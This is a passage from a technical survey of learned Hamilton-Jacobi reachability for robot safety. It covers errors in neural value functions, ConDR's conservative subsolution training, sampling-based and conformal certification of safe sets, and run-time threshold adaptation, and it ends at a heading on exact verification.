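Kinks in V can bias a network's errors in one direction. In front of the pillar, V contains the term |y|/2, so it has a sharp valley along the centreline, which a smooth network has to round. If the network replaces |y| with √(y² + 0.04), its value at (1.9, 0) is (1.9 + 0.2)/2 − 1 = +0.05, while the true value is −0.05, so it labels an unsafe state safe. One unit to the side of the centreline, the error is only 0.01. Valleys like this form where the control chooses between two escapes, because V takes the better of the two, and rounding them raises the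 value.

A network can also learn a function with kinks that V does not have. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, proved that without a disturbance, a function lies at or above V if it has limited slopes, matches the margin at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks. Any error in such a function therefore makes states look safer than they are. The false solution in the wall example is one such function.

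The direction of the error can reverse when there is an opponent. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, studied a pursuit game in which the pursuer is faster and the value is the time until capture. Wrong solutions with extra kinks lie below the true value, so an evader relying on one expects capture too soon, which is a cautious error. When the Hamiltonian is neither convex nor concave in the slopes of the value function, the errors need not all fall on one side.

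Jimenez and colleagues trained 120 networks on versions of this game in one, two and four dimensions. A standard network with periodic inputs reached a small residual in all 30 of its runs, but its values were wrong over most of the region every time. A network that also received the distance between the players found the correct solution in all 30 runs. The researchers can detect the wrong solutions without knowing the true values, because the true solution has ridges but no valleys. If the average of the values at two points on opposite sides of a state is much higher than the value at the state itself, the network has a false kink there.

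A wrong value at a short time-to-go also spreads to longer horizons, because it carries back to earlier states on the same trajectory. The best path from (1.9, 0) with two seconds left passes through (1.4, 0.5) after half a second. If the network returns +0.05 there instead of −0.05 and satisfies the equation exactly between the two states, it also returns +0.05 at (1.9, 0).

*CI-PINN* (2026) describes the same effect in other equations that evolve in time, where the initial error and the residuals accumulated so far control the error at any moment. In a test on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixtures separate, an ordinary physics-informed network's residual peaked sharply near the start and later fell, but the error in the solution stayed large. The curriculum in MPC-guided DeepReach limits this effect. When Feng and colleagues removed it, the safe volume left after their sampling-based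 correction fell from 94% to zero for a quadrotor and from 76% to zero for a race car.

Trajectories can also leave the region on which the network was trained. Suppose training covers only the strip |y| ≤ 0.5. The best path from (1.9, 0) leaves the strip at (1.4, 0.5), still 0.4 away from the pillar, and hits the pillar later. A function that treats leaving the strip as an escape equals x + |y| − 1.5 in front of the pillar when enough time is left. This function satisfies the equation exactly, because H = −1 + 1 = 0, but it gives +0.4 at (1.9, 0), which is an unsafe state.

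One remedy is to train on a larger region than the one of interest, although this does not always help. In *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2025), adding a buffer one unit wide around the region reduced the error 139-fold in a two-variable control problem with strong random noise. With weak noise, the edge of the region had almost no influence on the interior, and widening the region made the error up to 32 times as large because the same number of training steps had to cover more space.

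### Correct labels with a bad controller

A robot can also crash from a state that the network correctly labels safe, because the induced policy depends on the slopes of Vθ. Suppose that, in the pillar example, Vθ equals V plus a ripple of 0.01·sin(100y). Its values are off by at most 0.01, but the slope of the ripple reaches 1, twice the true sideways slope. A robot that starts at x = 2.5, just to the left of the centreline (y > 0), moves outwards only until y is about 0.02, where the sideways slope of Vθ turns negative. It then stays at that y until it hits the front of the pillar.

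Jang and Xiao found a similar mismatch for a ten-variable quadrotor in a large room full of spheres. As a reference, they counted a state as safe if at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle for a second. By this test, only 0.7% of the states that DeepReach labelled safe were unsafe, but its induced policy collided from 13% of the states it labelled safe. The network had the same training budget as one used for a much smaller room.

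A collision in a rollout therefore does not prove that the starting label was false. Comparing the labels with a grid solution separates the two problems, but is possible only in low dimensions. Givens and colleagues report false safe labels as a share of unsafe states, not of all states, so on Air3D, where 8.6% of states are unsafe, a false safe rate of 1% means that fewer than one in a thousand of all states has a false safe label. Givens and colleagues call these states false negatives, while Feng and colleagues call them false positives.

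### ConDR's construction and loss

Givens and colleagues changed the training so that the remaining errors fall mostly on the cautious side. Their method, Conservative DeepReach (ConDR), aims for a subsolution, which has to satisfy two inequalities:

Vθ ≤ l and q ≤ 0, where q = ∂Vθ/∂τ − H(x,∇Vθ).

By the comparison argument, a function that satisfies both everywhere lies at or below V. The first inequality holds by construction, as in Park and Tu's networks, but with softplus in place of the square:

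Vθ(x,τ) = l(x) − τ · softplus(Nθ(x,τ)), with softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ).

Softplus is always positive, so Vθ never exceeds l. The DeepReach and MADR baselines used the form l + τ·Nθ, which can exceed l. In the tests, DeepReach exceeded the margin by up to 0.018 on Air3D and 0.028 on Air6D.

No such construction is known for the second inequality, so training has to enforce it. ConDR aims for q ≤ −μ instead of q ≤ 0, where μ is a small safety margin. An error in q smaller than μ then still leaves q negative. The loss is the average over the training points of

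max(0, q + μ) + 1.2 · min(|q + μ|, l − Vθ) + 0.15 · max(0, −q − μ).

The first part is a one-sided penalty, which is zero wherever q is at or below −μ. On its own, it would allow functions that are far too cautious. In the pillar example, l − 2τ has q ≤ −1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero. But with two seconds left, this function labels every state within four units of the pillar unsafe.

The part with weight 1.2 prevents this. It is zero only if q = −μ or Vθ = l, so it pushes the network towards the largest function that satisfies both inequalities. For l − 2τ, it is large almost everywhere in front of the pillar. The last part, which has a small weight, pulls q back up towards −μ and makes training easier.

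The combined loss penalizes errors in both directions, but it penalizes those on the dangerous side more. As an example, the state is (2.5, 0.5) with plenty of time left, the network value is 0.6, the slope along x is 0.5 and μ = 0.02. If the slope along y is 0.3 instead of the correct 0.5, the error is on the dangerous side, q = 0.2 and the loss is 0.22 + 1.2·0.22 = 0.48. If the slope along y is 0.7, then q = −0.2 and the loss is half as large, 1.2·0.18 + 0.15·0.18 = 0.24.

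### The margin-shifted solution

ConDR trains towards the exact solution Vμ of a slightly altered equation,

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x,∇V) + μ, V − l } = 0, with V(x,0) = l(x).

Givens and colleagues proved that

V − μτ ≤ Vμ ≤ V.

The upper bound holds because Vμ satisfies both subsolution inequalities. For the lower bound, subtracting μτ from V leaves the spatial slopes unchanged and lowers the slope in τ by μ, so V − μτ satisfies the inequalities of the altered equation and cannot exceed that equation's solution.

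For the pillar, the altered equation in effect subtracts μ from the value for every second until the robot's closest approach. A robot starting at (2.5, 0) is closest to the pillar after 1.25 seconds, so with μ = 0.02 the value there falls from 0.25 to 0.225. The tip of the BRT moves from x = 2 to about x = 2.04.

The theorem applies to Vμ, but a trained network only approximates it. At (1.9, 0), Vμ is −0.069, so an error of +0.1 would still label this unsafe state safe. The margin makes such false labels rarer but does not rule them out.

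The margin also allows for some error in the model of the dynamics. If q ≤ −μ for the modelled system and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most μ, then q ≤ 0 for the true system, and Vθ is still a subsolution. To test this, Givens and colleagues trained networks with μ between 0 and 0.1 and made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the model. Collision rates stayed level until the relative change in speed reached roughly μ, then rose. With μ = 0, the network's performance deteriorated almost as quickly as DeepReach's. Larger margins made the learned BRT less accurate, roughly in proportion to μ.

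### Results on four systems

The tests used a horizon of one second and the same sine network for every method. A fourth method, ConDR-MADR, added MADR's rollout labels to ConDR's loss. The margin was 0.02, except on the 13-variable quadrotor, where it was 0.085. Air3D and Air6D have grid solutions for comparison, and the table gives averages over five and three training runs, respectively. The overlap is between the learned BRT and the true one.

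| Method | Air3D: unsafe labelled safe | Air3D: safe labelled unsafe | Air3D: overlap | Air6D: unsafe labelled safe | Air6D: safe labelled unsafe | Air6D: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 0.939 | 1.23% | 0.32% | 0.950 |
| MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 0.952 | 1.96% | 0.40% | 0.933 |
| ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.929 | 0.06% | 0.65% | 0.924 |
| ConDR-MADR | 1.72% | 0.20% | 0.963 | 0.23% | 0.52% | 0.936 |

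ConDR had the fewest false safe labels on both systems. On Air3D, four of its five runs had none, so the average comes entirely from the fifth. ConDR's values were at or below the true ones at 96% of states on Air3D and 99% on Air6D.

ConDR also had the lowest overlap on both systems, because overlap counts both kinds of error equally. Out of 100,000 random states in Air3D, about 8,630 are unsafe. MADR labels about 230 of these safe and about 190 safe states unsafe, making about 420 errors in total. ConDR makes about 660 errors, so its BRT matches the true one less closely than MADR's, but it is safer to use because only eight of those errors are false safe labels.

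Adding rollout labels to ConDR raised its false safe rate on both systems, and on Air3D the combination did worse than plain DeepReach. Givens and colleagues attribute this to the labels pulling the network away from the one-sided target.

The other two systems, the quadrotor and a nine-variable problem with three cooperating vehicles, have no grid solution, so Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points on each of the four systems and checked the two inequalities directly. DeepReach and MADR violated at least one inequality at 25% to 52% of the points, ConDR at 1% to 3%, and ConDR-MADR at 7% to 11%. These figures count every violation, however small. A very accurate network whose errors have random signs would also violate the inequalities about half the time, so the figures show the direction of the errors better than their size.

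To account for the size of the violations, they computed a bound δ that covers them on 99% of the sampled region with 99.9% confidence, and enlarged each learned BRT accordingly. ConDR's enlarged BRT was the smallest on every system. For the three vehicles it filled 25% of the state space, compared with 38% for DeepReach and 49% for MADR. Part of this gap arises because the baselines can exceed the margin and need a shift of 2δ, while ConDR needs only δ. The enlarged sets are still not guaranteed to be sound, because the remaining 1% of the region can contain violations of any size.

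### Collisions with a safety filter

Givens and colleagues also used each network as a safety filter. A simple controller flew straight ahead until Vθ fell to zero, when the induced policy took over. In the pursuit games, the opponent either always turned towards the evader or followed a policy learned by DeepReach. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR | ConDR-MADR |
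|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Air3D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| Air6D, safe starts, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Air6D, safe starts, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Three vehicles, unverified starts | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
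| Quadrotor, unverified starts | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every test. Its filter intervened about as often as the others, except on the quadrotor, where it intervened on 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach's. Collisions may have been unavoidable from some of the unverified starting states.

The 7.8% on Air6D is more serious, because the grid solution had confirmed that every start was safe. False labels are unlikely to be the main cause, since ConDR mislabelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states. More probably, the filter intervened only when there was no room for error, and then steered using inaccurate slopes of the learned value function.

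### What each part contributes

Givens and colleagues added and removed parts of the method on Air3D, and their results show that the construction matters at least as much as the loss. Collisions are counted in runs that start from safe states, with the simple pursuer.

| Version | Overlap | Unsafe labelled safe | Points violating an inequality | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.939 | 0.22% | 25.3% | 4.6% |
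| DeepReach with softplus construction | 0.963 | 0.14% | 23.4% | 1.9% |
| Construction and one-sided penalty only, μ = 0 | 0.086 | 0% | 0% | 34.8% |
| ConDR with μ = 0 | 0.962 | 0.21% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
| ConDR without the construction | 0.924 | 1.07% | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| ConDR without the part weighted 1.2 | 0.707 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ConDR | 0.929 | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The softplus construction alone more than halved DeepReach's collisions and improved the overlap, so it seems worth using with any loss function. Without it, the rest of ConDR did worse than DeepReach. The margin accounts for most of the drop in violations, and with μ = 0 violations were as common as in DeepReach.

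The one-sided penalty on its own produced a network that labelled every state unsafe. The network was sound, since it never labelled an unsafe state safe, but flying with its filter led to twice as many collisions as flying without one. Because every value was negative, the induced policy was always in control, and the slopes of the value function gave it no useful direction.

### Comparing volumes at equal safety

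A simpler way to reduce false safe labels is to apply a level shift to an ordinary DeepReach network. Givens and colleagues compared the methods by setting each network's threshold so that all had the same false safe rate, then measuring how much of the state space each resulting BRT filled.

| BRT volume at a false safe rate of at most 1% | Air3D | Air6D |
|---|---|---|
| True BRT | 8.63% | 7.36% |
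| DeepReach | 9.00% | 7.60% |
| MADR | 8.86% | 7.79% |
| ConDR | 8.82% | 7.63% |
| ConDR-MADR | 8.84% | 7.54% |

On Air3D, ConDR's BRT is 2% smaller than DeepReach's, so ConDR does more than shift the boundary outwards. On Air6D the two BRTs are practically equal in size, and a shifted DeepReach network would do about as well by this measure. The comparison used false safe rates of 1% to 5%, much higher than ConDR's own, so it does not show which method rejects fewer safe states at ConDR's rates.

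ConDR's advantage is clearer in the filter tests. On Air3D, DeepReach and MADR avoided all collisions only when their filters used a switching threshold of 0.03 or higher, and they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did with a threshold of zero.

### Other one-sided losses

MPC-guided DeepReach used an earlier one-sided loss in its fine-tuning phase. When the network labels an unsafe state safe, Feng and colleagues multiply the usual penalty by 100 and by the network's value. Omitting this phase reduced the verified safe volume from 76% to 67% for the race car but by less than one percentage point for the quadrotor. The penalty applies only at states with rollout labels, while ConDR can check its inequalities at any state.

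Jang and Xiao use the same inequalities as ConDR but prevent excessive caution differently. Their loss rewards high values directly:

loss = −(average of Vθ) + ρ · average of max(0, q + μ)².

Here ρ is a penalty weight that the training program raises when violations are too frequent and lowers otherwise. They proved that, without a disturbance, subsolutions can come arbitrarily close to V at any safe state, so maximising the values under these constraints is not inherently overcautious.

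The network has four outputs and uses the highest. The maximum of several subsolutions is also a subsolution, and unlike a single smooth function it can have a valley-shaped kink. In the pillar example, (x + y)/2 − 1 describes passing on one side and (x − y)/2 − 1 passing on the other. Both satisfy the inequalities in front of the pillar, and their maximum is exactly V. Their average, x/2 − 1, violates the second inequality because it has no sideways slope. Using four outputs instead of one reduced the missed share of the true safe set from 1.54% to 0.89%. The four outputs gave nearly identical safe sets, though, so the benefit came mainly during training.

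The one-sided loss was tested on a three-variable car among round obstacles, using a network that takes nearby obstacles as input. Training on the ordinary two-sided residual missed 0.69% of the safe set, but it produced false safe labels and collisions in 0.14% of rollouts. The one-sided loss missed 0.89% of the safe set and produced neither. Of 18 networks trained with the one-sided loss, including deliberately weakened designs, 17 had no false safe labels and no collisions.

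These results hold only for the kinds of input the network was trained on. In a wider set of tests, the final network labelled 784 unsafe grid points as safe, all in one cluttered scene. At each point, the network's input included an obstacle larger than any in its training data.

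## Probabilistic correction by sampling trajectories

One-sided training makes false safe labels rarer but doesn't limit how many remain, which simulation can do. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) start rollouts from random states that the network labels safe, and raise the threshold for safety until no rollout fails. This gives a smaller safe set, with a statistical guarantee on the fraction of it that is still unsafe. Feng and colleagues used a later version of this test to obtain the verified volumes they report for MPC-guided DeepReach.

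### The level shift

For a starting state x, let J(x) be the smallest margin along the rollout under the induced policy over the full horizon T. The rollout fails if J(x) ≤ 0. The level shift is the highest learned value among the states whose rollouts fail:

δ = max { Vθ(x,T) : J(x) ≤ 0 }.

The corrected safe set contains the states with Vθ(x,T) > δ. By the definition of δ, any state whose rollout fails has a learned value of at most δ, so the rollout from every state in the corrected set succeeds, which means J(x) > 0. Since V is the best result that any control can achieve, V(x,T) ≥ J(x) > 0, and every state in the set is safe.

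This argument works for any function Vθ and any policy, however poor. A poor network only makes δ larger and the safe set smaller.

In the pillar example with R = 1, suppose the network again rounds the valley along the centreline by replacing |y| with √(y² + 0.04), and its policy always steers outwards, so that rollouts fail exactly where V ≤ 0. The failing state with the highest learned value is the tip of the BRT at (2, 0), where Vθ = 0.1, so δ = 0.1. The corrected boundary on the centreline is then at x = 2, which is exactly right. One unit to the side, the true boundary is at x = 1 and the corrected one is at x = 1.18, although the network's error there was only 0.01, because the correction applies the shift set by the largest error to every state.

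*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) points out that a level shift leaves the slopes of the value function unchanged, so the induced policy also stays the same. The correction removes from the safe set the states from which this policy fails, even if a better controller could have kept the system safe.

### Estimating the shift from samples

Finding δ exactly would mean searching the whole state space for the worst failing state. Lin and Bansal estimate it in rounds:

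1. Set the threshold to −∞, so that the first round covers the whole region.
2. Draw N random states, spread uniformly over the states whose learned value is above the threshold, and simulate a rollout from each.
3. If any rollouts fail, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among their starting states and go back to step 2 with new states.
4. If none fails, stop and use the current threshold as δ.

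They choose the number of samples per round from

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

With probability at least 1 − β, the unsafe fraction of the final set is then at most ε. For ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives N = 75,683. N grows only logarithmically as β shrinks, so even β = 10⁻⁶ would require about 29,600 samples. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies N by ten.

Lin and Bansal derive the guarantee from scenario optimisation, a theory of optimisation problems with a constraint for every possible case. An engineer solves such a problem for a random sample of cases, and the theory bounds the chance that the solution violates the constraint for a new case. Here the cases are starting states, and the threshold is the only quantity to optimise.

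A direct argument gives the same guarantee. Suppose that at the start of some round, more than a fraction ε of the current set leads to failed rollouts. The chance that N independent samples all miss these states is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, or about 10⁻³³ with the numbers above. Even over a thousand rounds, the chance of stopping too early would be below 10⁻²⁹. The argument depends on drawing new states in every round. By the same bound, about 36,800 samples would be enough for a single round at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

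### How much of the safe set survives

Lin and Bansal first tested the method on a deliberately bad network, which they trained with DeepReach for 8,000 iterations instead of 100,000. The task was to keep a car with three state variables from hitting a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. The algorithm stopped after four rounds with δ = 0.3728, so the corrected safe set included only states where the network predicted a clearance of more than 37 centimetres. In the slices they compared with a grid solution, the corrected BRT completely covered the true one. Of a million further rollouts from the corrected safe set, about three failed.

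Most of the network's errors were at headings near π, but the shift also removed safe states at headings where the network was nearly right. To keep more of these states, they trained a second network to predict where rollouts would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and ran the algorithm separately on each group. Grouping the states this way increased the safe volume by 35%. Errors in the second network do not invalidate the guarantee, because its predictions are only used to group the states.

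When the network was fully trained on the same car problem, δ was −0.0016. Its safe set had been slightly too small, so the correction enlarged it. In a version where the car has to reach the circle, the correction removed 10% of the safe set. For three cars that must avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables, it removed 26%.

They also introduced a rocket-landing benchmark. The rocket's six state variables are its horizontal and vertical position, heading, two velocities and turn rate. It has to come within 20 metres of the landing point horizontally and below a height of 20 metres. Since low values now mean success, the algorithm lowers the threshold instead of raising it. After the correction, about five in a million rollouts failed to reach the landing zone, the same rate as for the three cars.

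These measured rates are far below the guaranteed 10⁻³ because the guarantee has to hold even for an extremely unlucky sample. When 75,683 rollouts all succeed, the failing fraction is typically about 10⁻⁵ or less.

### Allowing for some failures

The algorithm continues until a round has no failures, so a few bad states with high learned values can force it to discard a large part of the safe set. Taking more samples makes this worse because they include more such states, which raises the threshold. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore counts failures instead of eliminating them.

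They fix a candidate safe set, draw N states from it and count the number k of failed rollouts. With probability at least 1 − β, the unsafe fraction of the set is at most ε if

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N,i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. For a set chosen in advance, this is the standard exact confidence bound for a proportion, which a factory could also use to limit the share of defective parts in a batch. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

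In one test on the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 rollouts failed, which is 0.0198%. With β = 0.1, the formula gives ε = 0.021%. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, it gives about 0.0265%, so the bound is only about a quarter larger at near-certain confidence. If no rollout had failed, the same β and number of samples would have given ε = 0.001%.

Tolerating failures can preserve a large part of the safe set. At a safety level of 99.999%, with no failures allowed, the certified set for the three cars filled 56% of the state space. Lowering the level to 99.974% raised this to 81%, but also made the permitted unsafe fraction 26 times as high. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the unsafe states are.

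Unlike the first theorem, this one assumes that the set was chosen before sampling. An engineer who computes ε for many thresholds and keeps the largest set that meets the target may have picked one that passed by luck. Testing the chosen set again on new samples avoids this problem. Alternatively, a union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the thresholds considered. With a thousand thresholds, listed in advance and each tested at β = 10⁻¹⁶, the total is at most 10⁻¹³, so this correction barely reduces the confidence. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares scenario optimization with the holdout method, which uses a separate test set, and with split conformal prediction.

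### The link to conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a general method for bounding the error of a model's predictions. It sets aside calibration data, scores each item by how wrong the model's prediction was, and uses a high quantile of these scores as a bound on the next item's score. The next item must be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the items is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among all the scores.

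For a reachable tube, Lin and Bansal use −J(x) as the score, so a safe rollout has a negative score. If k of N rollouts failed, the other N − k scores are negative, and the largest of these has rank N − k. A new score is at or below it with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). For the three cars, this bound is 99.980%.

That figure averages over possible calibration samples. Lin and Bansal give more detail by describing the safe fraction of the set with a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Its mean is also 99.980%, and it narrows as N grows. The safe fraction of a fixed set is a single unknown number, so the distribution is best understood as a list of confidence bounds, one for each β. These bounds are identical to those from the binomial formula.

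The results agree because any split conformal problem can be written as a scenario program with one variable, as Lin and Bansal proved. The program is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the highest few. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, proved connections in both directions. With one variable and k discarded samples, their scenario bound on the expected violation rate is (k + 1)/(N + 1), the same as the conformal result. Both papers describe their connection as the first. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends it to more general procedures that discard samples, and describes the extension as a new interpretation, not a stronger bound. Choosing one theory over the other therefore does not make a tube safer.

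### Retraining on rollout results

The certified set also depends on how well Vθ ranks the states. If unsafe states have high learned values, any threshold that excludes them also excludes many safe ones. Ranking states by J would be ideal, because the induced policy succeeds from exactly the states where J(x) > 0.

Lin and Bansal therefore retrain a copy of the network on pairs of a state and its rollout result J(x). They weight errors on the cautious side a thousandth as much as errors on the dangerous side. They then compare versions of the retrained network on a separate validation set and keep the one whose highest value at an unsafe state is lowest. They use this copy only to determine the boundary of the safe set, and the original network still controls the system.

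The table shows the share of the state space that they could certify with ε at most 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

In the plain landing problem, much of the gain came from states whose trajectories leave the training region at the bottom. The learned values there were wrong, but the policy still landed the rocket in the rollouts.

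The last problem adds a no-go zone 100 metres high beside the landing zone and forbids flying below the landing zone. DeepReach's values were so badly ordered that no threshold gave a certifiable set. Retraining changed only the labels, so DeepReach's policy must nevertheless have worked from at least about 19% of the state space. This also means that retraining cannot certify states where this policy fails but a better one would succeed.

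### Small fractions can hide large regions

The guarantee limits the unsafe fraction of the certified set's volume, but not where the unsafe states are. In the pillar example above, the correct shift is δ = 0.1. Suppose the algorithm reaches a threshold of 0.09 in a square region six units wide. The remaining unsafe states form a triangle at the tip of the BRT that takes up about 1/70,000 of the certified set. A round of 75,683 samples misses this triangle about a third of the time.

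If that happens, the certificate is correct, because the unsafe fraction is far below 10⁻³. But a robot whose task controller drives along the centreline enters the triangle every time. A safety filter set to activate when Vθ falls to 0.09 takes over at (1.98, 0), and from there the robot hits the pillar however it steers.

With more state variables, the unsafe region can also be wide. In nine dimensions, a box that spans 36% of every axis has only 0.01% of the volume. If the certified set fills nearly the whole domain, such a box could be entirely unsafe and the set would still meet a safety level of 99.99%. For ε = 10⁻³, the box could span 46% of every axis. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about conformal sets in general, which can contain a new sample with the required probability and still be far from the full reachable set. The bounds in *ConDR*,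 which come from sampled residuals instead of rollouts, share this limitation. Ruling out such a region requires a bound that holds at every state, like the certificates of Solanki and colleagues.

Another option is to sample only near the robot's current state. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated two-drone race with 12 state variables. The method starts with a cautious global certificate. If the current state is outside the certified region, the program takes the nearest point on the region's boundary, draws 158 random states from a ball around that point and simulates the learned policy from each. If any simulation fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and tries again with new samples. The drone follows the learned policy inside certified regions, and elsewhere a predictive controller tries to steer it back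 into one.

Local certification recovers safe states that the global certificate had rejected. Across 500 starting states, the combined controller overtook safely more often than any of the other methods tested. But 158 samples support only ε = 0.1 at β = 0.001. In 12 dimensions, a ball with 83% of another ball's radius contains only about 10% of its volume, so even a local certificate can allow a large unsafe region. Smith and colleagues state that ε applies to the sampling distribution, not to the states the drone meets in flight. An average control step also took 126 milliseconds to compute, which is too slow for a controller meant to act every 100 milliseconds.

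### Certifying the policy that runs

A safety filter switches to the induced policy only at the edge of the safe set. The states where it switches are not uniformly distributed, so a test on uniformly sampled starting states can give the wrong failure rate for the deployed robot.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, run the filtered system and pick one random state from each trajectory, because successive states of the same trajectory are not independent. They then measure how far the learned value at each sampled state exceeds the result that the learned safe policy achieves from there. They use a high quantile of these excesses as the filter's level shift. This gives a lower bound on the value at each state the robot meets, but the shift is the same at every state, and the stated probability is an average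 over states.

The new shift also changes when the filter intervenes, and therefore which states the robot visits. The calibration states no longer represent the visited states, so the exchangeability assumption can fail. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second stage. They run complete trajectories with the final filter, from initial states drawn from the distribution expected in use, and apply the same Beta distribution to the number of failures. This stage certifies the combination of task controller, filter and safe policy that will be deployed.

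Their test problem was a ten-variable highway scene in which a car overtakes another while a third approaches. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states. Violations occurred in 46% of 50 trials without a filter and in 2% to 22% with one, depending on the network. The worst network had the largest shift, so its filter intervened earliest. Tabbara and colleagues attribute its failures to this early intervention, because the safe policy took over in states unlike its training data. A larger shift is therefore not always safer when the filter changes the states the policy has to handle.

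Following whichever of the five networks had the highest lower bound at each step led to two failures in 50 trials, a violation rate of 4%. At 95% confidence, the binomial formula shows only that the true rate is below about 12%, so a useful certificate would need many more trajectories.

### Adapting the threshold at run time

The distribution can also change after deployment, for example when a road is slipperier than those in the training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the filter's threshold while the system runs. Before each step, the network predicts the safety value of the action. One step later, the program recomputes this value from the new observation and records how much too high the prediction was. The filter adds a quantile of these past excesses to its threshold, and an error occurs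 whenever a new excess is larger than that quantile.

After each step, the program updates the error rate αₜ that determines the quantile:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − errₜ),

where α is the target rate, λ is the size of the adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error. The long-run error rate therefore approaches α whatever the distribution of states, with no need for exchangeability. Starting from αₜ = 0.2, the rate after 600 steps is within three percentage points of the target.

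The filter was tested on simulated cars controlled from camera images. When random disturbances changed the steering, the learned safety value fell below the required level on 4.8 of about 606 steps per run with a fixed threshold, and on 1.7 with an adaptive one. In a harder navigation task with 1,000 steps per run, the value fell below that level on 140 steps with the fixed threshold and on 36 with the adaptive one at α = 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either threshold, compared with 5.9 without the filter.

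This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for a set of starting states. At this setting, it allows one misjudged step in five, and it measures errors against the network's own later values rather than against actual collisions. If the network is confidently wrong at both steps, the filter detects no error.

### Disturbances and simulation errors

The 2022 and 2023 methods assume no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal leave the worst case to future work. The proof is hard to extend to that case because its last step, V ≥ J, can fail when the simulated disturbance is milder than the worst one.

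The same caution applies to the result of Teoh and colleagues, whose quadrotor stayed safe in 98.9% of 100,000 simulated flights in wind. If the starting states were independent draws from the set of interest, the binomial formula would give an upper bound of about 1.4% on the failure rate at β = 10⁻¹⁶. But that bound would hold only for the simulated wind. Thorup and colleagues leave disturbances out of their docking problem and name this as the main limitation.

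Sampling many random disturbances can still miss unsafe states. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) simulated a rover that steers around obstacles using an inaccurate estimate of its own position. They ran 10,000 rollouts with random estimation errors from each state on a grid, and missed many of the unsafe states that a worst-case calculation found. The results had settled within the first tenth of the rollouts, so running more would hardly have helped. Random errors are very unlikely to keep pushing the rover in the most harmful direction for a whole run.

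Their worst-case calculation works because the controller is already fixed. The only remaining inputs are the disturbance d and the estimation error e, and both count as adversaries. The Hamiltonian loses its maximum over controls and becomes

H(x,p) = min over d and e of p·f(x, π(x + e), d),

where π is the controller and x + e is the state as the robot perceives it. A grid solver then computes the value function as usual.

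They applied this to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The calculation proved that the starting state was safe as long as the network's errors stayed within set bounds, which covered up to 99.68% of the errors on a test set of runway images. The guarantee depends on the dynamics model and on errors staying within these bounds, but not on random rollouts.

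Certificates from rollouts depend on the simulator in the same way. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, or the time steps skip the moment of closest approach, every sample can contain the same error, and increasing N will not reveal it. The worst-case calculation also needs a grid. Each value function took at most two seconds to compute for the aircraft, which has three state variables, but the three-car problem has nine and is too large to solve on a grid.

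## Exact verification of learned value functions

A sampling certificate allows a small fraction of states to be unsafe, and the robot may drive through those states. Formal verification instead proves that a condition holds at every state in a region. A solver searches the region for a counterexample, a state that breaks the condition, and the proof is complete when the solver has shown that none exists.

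### What a solver has to prove

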